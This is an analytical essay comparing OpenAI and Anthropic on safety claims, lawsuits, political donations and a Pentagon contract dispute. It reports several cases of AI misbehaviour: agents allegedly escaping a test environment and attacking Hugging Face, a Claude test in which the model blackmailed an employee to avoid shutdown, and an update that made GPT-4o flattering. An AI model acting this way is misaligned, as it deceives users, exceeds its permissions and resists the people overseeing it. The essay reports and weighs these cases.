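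The eight states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints, so the suits are not separate investigations. All but one of the attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is far smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The allegations may still be true, but courts have yet to test them.

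Even a well-documented death doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made worse, or how many it persuaded to get help.

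Epidemiologists solved this problem for cigarettes by comparing smokers with similar people who didn't smoke. Researchers could try the same with chatbots, but they would need years to follow enough people, and by then the companies would have replaced the models several times, whereas cigarettes changed little between 1954 and 1964. This is one reason to be careful about saying that AI companies "know" how much harm they do. They may know that some users have come to harm without knowing the rate.

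Amodei's fears are mostly about the future. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he says that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that Anthropic also thinks about losing control of its models. If he is right, the harm could exceed anything cigarettes have done. But these are still forecasts, and Amodei and his rivals can reasonably disagree about them, whereas by the 1960s nobody could reasonably deny that smoking causes lung cancer.

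### The benefits that cigarettes lack

Unlike cigarettes, AI also does, or could do, a great deal of good. Even JB McCuskey of West Virginia, one of the attorneys general suing OpenAI, said when he announced his suit that AI would cure cancer and help the military, but that "it can't hurt our children". Amodei told CBS that AI might compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years.

The benefits and the dangers can also come from the same ability. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous uses, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines as well. A company can't remove the dangerous part as if it were tar. It can refuse certain requests, watch for misuse or limit access, but these measures also get in the way of some legitimate users.

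The opioid companies, which Amodei also mentioned on television, therefore make a better comparison than the cigarette makers. Opioids relieve severe pain, and doctors would not want to do without them, but some manufacturers pushed them on people who didn't need them and lied about the risk of addiction. By that analogy, the right response to dangerous AI is honest labelling and control over who gets it. The tobacco comparison implies that people would be better off if nobody used AI, which Amodei plainly doesn't believe, since he sells Claude.

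Altman made the bluntest form of the argument about benefits in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology and the freedom it gives people. According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), he would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Ten days later, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her suit and said, "we refuse to accept that".

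Altman is right that societies accept some harm from useful things, such as cars, which kill more than a million people a year. His argument is weakest where one person gets the benefit and another suffers the harm. A teenager in a crisis gains little when ChatGPT helps somebody else write software. Bird's position also has a weakness, because a chatbot that never harmed anybody would probably have to refuse most questions about health.

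### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's leaders have been open about their belief that AI is dangerous. In 2023 Altman told an audience in San Francisco, "We work with dangerous technology that could be used in dangerous ways very frequently," but added that the benefits outweighed the costs (The Star, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'*, 2023). The same year he signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models, including OpenAI's own, would be "sobering for everybody".

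If the accusation is that OpenAI denies that its technology is harmful, as the cigarette makers did in 1954, it is wrong. OpenAI's leaders have said that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company publishes a report with each major model that describes how it tested the model for dangerous abilities and what it found. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes, whereas American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, when Congress required one.

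The plaintiffs in the lawsuits make a narrower accusation that fits the history better. They say OpenAI talks freely about AI's dangers in general but has misled people about the safety of its own products. Warnings about extinction don't help a parent decide whether a 14-year-old should be using ChatGPT.

Florida sued on these grounds in June, four months before the eight states, and named Altman personally as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe for teenagers "despite knowing the danger". It describes commercials in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts that encourage people to use it to manage their health. Florida objects that the commercials don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. This criticism of the commercials is fair, but ChatGPT itself shows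 that warning to anyone who uses it.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety. The states say this façade includes its nonprofit origins, its unkept pledge of computing power for safety research, and the age rating of 12 or 13 it gave its app. They also argue that OpenAI made some models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them.

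OpenAI's own account of one episode supports the point about flattery. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too eager to agree with users. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because people in trials liked it. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing OpenAI ignoring a warning about a product to please its users. But unlike the cigarette makers, who did nothing similar in 50 years, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation.

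OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. In August it had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and Fortune points out that all of the states' allegations may date from before that release. But in early October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did.

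California's case is the most serious for OpenAI on concealment. The state sued on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), over a July incident in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. The state says in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face.

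California concedes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it didn't have. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. In October, OpenAI said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. California says similar attacks were discovered later, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

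If California can prove this, OpenAI's conduct will resemble the Frank Statement more than its public warnings suggest. In that statement, cigarette makers promised to look after people's health, much as OpenAI promised to keep dangerous models contained. But some of the state's allegations also point to ignorance. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of an escape, so the company may have been careless without lying. If it only missed the signs, it did not know what it was supposedly hiding.

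The lawsuits may also discourage candour. Bird used Altman's frank comments to Politico against him within days, and a plaintiff who wants to prove that a company knew about a danger will start with the company's own warnings. Tobacco lawyers kept their clients' research hidden for this reason. If AI companies' lawyers do the same, the public will learn less about the risks, an outcome Amodei said on television that he wanted to avoid.

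### "Light" cigarettes and the healthier product

Tobacco history also provides a strong objection to Anthropic's own position, because cigarette makers marketed "healthier" alternatives too. In 1952 Lorillard launched Kent cigarettes with a new filter that contained asbestos, and promised "the greatest health protection in cigarette history".

Later the industry relied on "light" and "low tar" brands. Many had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and thinned the smoke, so testing machines measured less tar. Smokers who still wanted their nicotine covered the holes with their lips or fingers, took deeper puffs or smoked more cigarettes, and inhaled about as much tar as before. Kessler found that the companies had known this for decades and had used the brands to keep worried smokers from quitting. She banned the words "light" and "low tar" as fraudulent, and the companies eventually had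 to publish the sentence "There is no safe cigarette."

Similarly, the company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing it as less addictive than other opioids.

A critic could compare Claude to a light cigarette. People who are anxious about AI can buy it from a company that shares their anxiety and feel they have done something about the problem, but the product has many of the same faults as its competitors. CBS News describes a test in which Claude, given control of a fictional company's email, tried to blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic, nearly all the popular models from other companies did the same. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to China used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies, and criminals used it in other schemes.

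Anthropic's best reply is that AI companies can improve the safety of what they sell. Burning tobacco produces poisons whatever the filter, but developers can train a model to behave differently. Anthropic says that it made changes after the blackmail test and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. When CBS asked Amodei about the charge that Anthropic's precautions are "safety theater", he said that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future.

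The reply is sound in principle, but it faces a difficulty similar to that of the tar readings on light cigarettes, which accurately measured what a machine inhaled but not what smokers inhaled. Anthropic's retest shows what Claude did in a test, and a model might behave differently with real users and real email accounts. Checks by people who don't work for Anthropic help, though nobody has a complete solution. Comparing the two companies' practices requires evidence of what each has done, which the slogan doesn't provide.

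Anthropic has a better answer to the accusation of fraud. Kessler condemned the makers of light cigarettes because they knew the health benefit was doubtful and hid it. The public knows about the blackmail test and the Chinese hackers because Anthropic disclosed them. There is no published evidence that anyone at Anthropic claims Claude is safer than ChatGPT while believing it isn't.

The comparison also depends on what customers would do without the healthier product. Light cigarettes did harm largely because the alternative was to quit smoking. Most companies that buy Claude would otherwise buy a model from OpenAI or Google, so even a modest improvement in safety would do some good. This defence is weaker for people who would otherwise have avoided AI, and for politicians who might have regulated it sooner if no company had seemed to be handling it responsibly. Nobody knows how many such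 people there are.

A fair comparison would also have to account for the companies' different customers. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses at the time of the CBS interview, and its terms restrict Claude's consumer service to adults. ChatGPT has far more users, including many teenagers. OpenAI would probably face more lawsuits over harm to children even if the two models were equally safe, so the lack of a similar wave of lawsuits against Anthropic is weak evidence that Claude is healthier. Anthropic can fairly say that excluding minors is itself a safety measure, although OpenAI could reply that many of them would then use something worse.

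Since 2009, American law has required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration before advertising a tobacco product as less harmful. In 2019 the agency allowed a Swedish company to say that its snus, a smokeless tobacco placed under the lip, carries a lower risk of several diseases than cigarettes. So even tobacco can have a healthier alternative. No American regulator approves comparable claims about AI in advance.

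Until one does, "healthier" would be easier for Anthropic to defend. "Healthy" implies that Claude is good for people regardless of what they would otherwise have used, which is a much stronger claim than any Amodei has made in public.

### The Super Bowl advertisements

Hagey links Anthropic's strategy of being the healthy alternative to a campaign it ran during the Super Bowl in February 2026. The campaign was about advertising in chatbots, not suicide, weapons or losing control of AI, and it attacked OpenAI "without naming it", as Hagey put it in To Vima.

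Anthropic's commercials used the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In them, actors play chatbots that start selling things in the middle of a conversation. In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother. The woman playing the chatbot gives him sensible advice and then recommends a dating site for young men who want to meet older women. In another, the chatbot tells a young man who wants stronger stomach muscles about insoles that will make him look taller.

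OpenAI had announced in January that it would test ads in the United States for adults who used ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from the answers, and that it would not sell users' conversations. It also said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The test began the day after the game.

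OpenAI had therefore ruled out the kind of advertising shown in Anthropic's commercials. Altman wrote on X that he found the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and accused Anthropic of using "a deceptive ad to critique theoretical deceptive ads that aren't real". He also argued that advertising pays for free access, and that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people.

Altman had the stronger argument about the facts, because a viewer who knew only the commercials would have been misled about OpenAI's plans. Anthropic could reply that the slogan was literally true, that everyone recognises a parody, and that it never mentioned OpenAI. But a company whose brand depends on candour shouldn't rely on literal truth, since the makers of light cigarettes could also say their tar figures were literally true.

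Anthropic's commercials are easier to defend if it meant them as a warning about where advertising leads. People tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages, so a company that earns money from advertisers has a motive to use what it learns. Altman himself said in 2024 that he found combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a last resort. Less than two years later OpenAI was preparing to introduce ads, so users have some reason to wonder how long the restrictions announced in January will last.

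In its defense, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). That rule covers what other companies may advertise inside ChatGPT, so it doesn't address Florida's complaint about how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT itself to families.

Anthropic's promise isn't permanent either. When it announced in February that Claude would stay ad-free, it said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Avoiding ads also costs Anthropic less than it would OpenAI, because businesses already pay for most of its work and it has fewer free users to support. The pledge still has some value for Claude users, but it reflects Anthropic's business model and reveals very little about the dangers that led Amodei to talk about tobacco.

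### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI employees have turned the comparison against Anthropic. In Roose's reporting, some called the Amodei siblings hypocrites for warning the world about a race to build AI while helping to speed it up. On this view, Anthropic is in a worse position than a cigarette maker that believes its own denials, because Anthropic believes its product could be catastrophic and makes it anyway. Other critics in Silicon Valley told CBS that Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his business.

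The two criticisms don't fit together well. If Amodei is exaggerating for commercial reasons, he isn't knowingly building something he thinks may be catastrophic. If he means what he says, warning people doesn't in itself make him a hypocrite, and his critics have to show that Anthropic makes the danger worse. He would say that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, and that it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. A similar argument would have been a poor excuse for a tobacco executive, because one more brand of cigarettes did nothing to make the others less deadly. Amodei's version depends on Anthropic's example or research making other companies safer.

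In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. This makes the charge of hypocrisy more pressing, since Anthropic went on releasing new models. But a company that slowed down alone might only lose its place to a less careful one, so asking everyone to slow down together is consistent with not wanting to go first.

Altman backed Amodei's call the same day, Stanciuc reports, so OpenAI's employees could make much the same complaint about their own chief executive. He had called the coming models "sobering" only days before OpenAI expected to release one of them. He differs from Amodei over who should control the technology. In the Politico interview, he rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes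 would apply only to the most advanced models. That doesn't quite answer him, because those are the models he was worried about one laboratory keeping to itself.

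## Political donations and the Pentagon contract

Amodei used the word "evil" about a donation to a super PAC. The donation is public because super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. American law caps each donor's gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars per election, but two court rulings in 2010 allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs, so wealthy donors usually give to them instead.

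### Two donations of $25 million

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, made two political donations of $25 million each in 2025. One went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, and the other to Leading the Future, which supports candidates of either party who favour light regulation of AI. Hagey wrote that the donation Amodei condemned went to a pro-Trump super PAC, so he meant the one to MAGA Inc. In autumn 2026, newspapers reported that Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million, which Leading the Future had been counting on.

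Brockman wrote on X that he and his wife supported policies that advance American innovation, and he praised the administration for talking directly to the AI industry. In February 2026 he told Wired that his political giving served OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. OpenAI treats the gifts as private, which is legally correct, but Brockman's explanation makes it harder to separate his politics from his job.

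Hagey doesn't say why Amodei chose the word "evil". The best clue is the message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March, in which he listed reasons he thought the Trump administration disliked the company. One was that Anthropic hadn't donated to Trump, while Brockman had given a lot. If Amodei thought Brockman was buying favour with a government that was punishing Anthropic, he had a more personal reason for anger than disagreement with Trump's policies. Still, "evil" is a strong word for giving to a sitting president's super PAC, which many business leaders do.

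Altman's best-known gift to Trump was much smaller. In December 2024 he said he would give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund, which pays for ceremonies, not campaigning. Amazon and Meta gave the same amount.

### The committees on each side

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry and would match David Sacks's approach at the White House. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

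Anthropic supports the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. As a nonprofit rather than a super PAC, the group can keep its donors secret, but Anthropic announced the gift.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (announced) | Sam Altman | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
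| 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| By July 2026 | Donors listing OpenAI as their employer | Bores and two other candidates | About $220,000 |
| July 2026 (pledged) | A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $200,000 |

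Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can claim to have stayed out of the argument over who should regulate them. Anthropic has put company money into politics. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, but its president has personally given more than twice as much as Anthropic, and much of his fortune comes from OpenAI.

The last two rows show how divided OpenAI's staff were. The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. Inc. (2026) reported that it had raised about $742,000 by the end of June and hoped to reach $15 million for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future's main super PAC had already raised nearly $76 million, about a hundred times what the Guardrails Alliance had raised. The other two candidates in the table are Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator.

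### How OpenAI's staff pressed Brockman

On 1 June 2026 OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future in a statement titled *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," OpenAI wrote. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct Leading the Future's activities and had no visibility into its operations. It also condemned "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

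Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day, according to Lovely's (2026) *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor article published on 2 October that draws on internal Slack messages. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public didn't learn of this until 30 September, when the New York Times reported it.

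*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and one in the Wall Street Journal. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in total, with the second half due in the first quarter of 2026. Employees had criticised the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's reversal.

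The word "forced" in Semafor's headline may be slightly too strong. The second payment was already late when OpenAI published its statement, and Brockman had said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He may have had doubts for months. But when he wrote to the staff, he cited their distress as the problem, so their complaints clearly mattered.

OpenAI's statement also did not mention Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global policy work. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that he was among the people who advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. It adds that people in AI policy believe he picked one of the group's leaders, but this is hearsay. OpenAI's statement may be literally true, since advising on how to create a group is different from directing it. Still, readers who knew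 about Lehane's part would have formed a different view of the company's distance from Leading the Future.

### How the Pentagon dispute developed

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month earlier, OpenAI had won a one-year contract also worth up to $200 million. During the later dispute, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman describes, the military used a targeting system containing Claude to help choose and rank targets in Iran.

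Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order is a better source than the news coverage because both sides accepted most of the facts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Both had been in Anthropic's terms from the start, and the Pentagon had still given the company a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review.

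Amodei's case was partly technical. He wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake might be so grave. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, the government can already buy records about Americans from data brokers, and AI can combine them far faster than human analysts could.

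On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly for suppliers that a hostile power might use for sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to the military and the second that the military needs it.

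Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth applied the supply chain label and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified work.

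Negotiations with Anthropic nevertheless continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft with the comment "I think we are very close here." Michael had written two days earlier that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the Pentagon's use of a procurement law that covers sensitive military computer systems. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the Pentagon's use of a 2018 law on supply chain security.

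Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the government had since backed away from this claim. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government still argued that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company, but Lin found that this argument rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, and wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

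Four weeks later, on 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports regulation.

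The two rulings are legally compatible because they apply different laws, but the judges read the government's motives very differently and also disagree about the refusals. The government's main example in Lin's court came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. We can learn little from that about the special version the military used.

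As a result, the military still can't use Claude, and its contractors can't use it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. These restrictions are much narrower than those in Hegseth's original post. Government lawyers conceded in Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

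On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases.

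Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic four days after it sued. OpenAI also said publicly that the Pentagon should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The contract terms compared

OpenAI published extracts from its contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and Anthropic's terms came out in the litigation.

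| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | A usage policy that allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, compliance with existing law; from 2 March, no deliberate tracking or monitoring, even with data bought from companies |
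| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Intelligence agencies | Have used Claude since 2024 | No use by the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
| Where the model runs | On the platforms of Anthropic's partners | In the cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
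| Detecting violations | Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs its own monitoring software |

Anthropic's restriction on weapons is clearly stronger than OpenAI's. It bans a use outright, while OpenAI's ban applies only where another rule already requires a human in control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the policies as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later wouldn't change what the military may do with its models. If a court agreed, that would be a real protection, but the military could still do anything those policies allowed in 2026, and they do not ban autonomous weapons.

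The amended clause brings OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. In one respect it goes further, because it covers deliberate monitoring of individual Americans as well as mass surveillance. But the word "deliberate" also weakens the clause, because an agency that searches a huge foreign database and finds many Americans in it could say it wasn't deliberately monitoring them. This is close to the accident Amodei had warned about, in which Claude would collect more information on Americans than the user intended.

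OpenAI's advantage is in enforcement. It says it will run the safety systems around its models and can use classifiers, programs that sort requests and flag suspicious ones, to check that the military respects its limits. Anthropic had only a promise, so it would probably have learned from a journalist if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI (2026) had some basis for claiming that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's", because it included more kinds of safeguard. Whether these restrict the Pentagon more depends on whether one puts more trust in a broad ban that nobody can police or a looser one that the supplier can partly monitor.

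Amodei thought the monitoring was nearly worthless. A model analysing an image can't determine whether a person will review its answer before a weapon fires, or whether a set of phone records came from Americans or foreigners and how the government obtained them. In the leaked message, quoted by The Decoder, he estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He gave no data for the percentages, but the underlying point is sound and would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

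### The leaked message and the apology

Amodei wrote the message on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement. The Information published it on 4 March. He called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and accused Altman of a pattern of supporting Anthropic's limits in public while signing a contract that undermined them. He also thought Altman was weakening Anthropic's public support and so making it easier for the administration to punish the company.

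In her order, Lin quotes Amodei's phrase "straight up lies" more fully than the press did. In the passage she quotes, he applies it to "a lot of OpenAI and DoW messaging" (the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon). He was therefore accusing the government as well as Altman, which most retellings leave out.

In the most damaging line, Amodei explained why the administration had turned on Anthropic: "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)," as The Information reports. People involved in the discussions told Semafor that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the message leaked. Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon was still willing to make a deal that morning. The leak may well have prevented a settlement, but it can't have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed it the day before.

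On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the tone of the message, which he had written on a difficult day. He said it was out of date and didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw the claim that OpenAI had misled people or apologise to Altman in particular. Judging by the remarks Hagey reported three weeks later, his private opinion of the company had probably not softened.

Altman replied indirectly the same day. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. His reply addresses the remark about Trump better than the charge of lying. It is also a doubtful description of what Anthropic did. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, but a supplier is normally just as free to decline a contract, and Anthropic had offered to leave quietly.

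Altman's point is stronger against a supplier that wants to stay and keep a say in how the military uses its product. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed exceptions. But a commander under attack can't reasonably wait for a company in San Francisco to answer the phone, and, as Amodei admits, nobody elected him to make that decision.

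### Whether OpenAI was dishonest about its deal

Altman's public support for Anthropic's limits is the best evidence for Amodei's charge. In the last days before the deadline, Altman said OpenAI shared those limits. He then signed a contract for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. Someone who had heard only his first statement would have expected OpenAI to insist on the same bans.

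The surveillance clause also counts against him. OpenAI presented the agreement as ruling out mass domestic surveillance, then rewrote that part within three days. The additions cover personal data that the government buys commercially, which the original extract did not mention. Amodei wrote in the leaked message that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. If he is right, OpenAI at first signed without the protection that had mattered most in Anthropic's negotiation, while claiming to have improved on the result.

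Altman admitted a different mistake. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote on X, according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deemed 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). He said the issues were complex and needed clear communication. OpenAI was already making promises about the revised agreement, but on 3 March Axios' sources said that the two sides had not yet formally signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

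However, OpenAI itself published the words "all lawful purposes" the day after the announcement. A company trying to hide how much it had conceded would probably not have put the concession on its website, where lawyers and rivals could scrutinize it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Altman publicly opposed the designation, which would be odd if he wanted to help the government punish Anthropic.

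An honest difference of principle also explains much of what OpenAI did. One view is that elected governments should decide how the military uses a technology, courts should enforce the limits, and a supplier should add only technical safeguards. Altman could believe this and still oppose autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei thinks the law is years behind what AI can do, so until Congress catches up, a contract may be the only thing that prevents a use nobody thought to ban. The weakness of the first view is that it relies on the government to restrain itself. The second lets an unelected executive exercise power over national defence, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's old worry about who should control powerful AI.

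Amodei's two main accusations are also hard to reconcile. He believed that the administration targeted Anthropic for political reasons, and that OpenAI won its contract by accepting terms that offered little real protection. If the Pentagon's objection was political, it might have granted OpenAI protections that it had refused Anthropic, and OpenAI's boast could be partly true. The March amendment gives some support to that reading, because the Pentagon accepted a fairly broad surveillance clause from OpenAI within days. If OpenAI's terms did offer little protection, the Pentagon had an ordinary commercial reason to prefer OpenAI, even without a grudge against Anthropic. Most likely both motives played a part, and a real contract dispute turned into punishment once Anthropic refused publicly.

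I think "misleading" is a fair word for how OpenAI described the deal in its first weekend, especially on surveillance. "Mendacious" implies that Altman knew the description was false, and the public evidence doesn't show that. Amodei had distrusted Altman for years, and he wrote the message within hours of losing his largest government customer, so he was unlikely to consider that Altman might have been careless.

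## Whether Anthropic behaves more safely than OpenAI

Anthropic's safety record is somewhat better than OpenAI's, but the gap is too small to justify calling Anthropic a "healthy alternative". "Safer" could mean that a company keeps stricter promises, builds models that do better on tests, is more willing to hold back dangerous models, or lets outsiders see more of what it does. Anthropic is modestly more open. Neither company is clearly ahead on tests or on holding models back, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise that had most distinguished it from OpenAI.

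### What each company has promised

Both companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards they must have before they train or release more capable models. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

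Anthropic originally promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why it dropped this promise, giving the familiar argument that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had become a problem.

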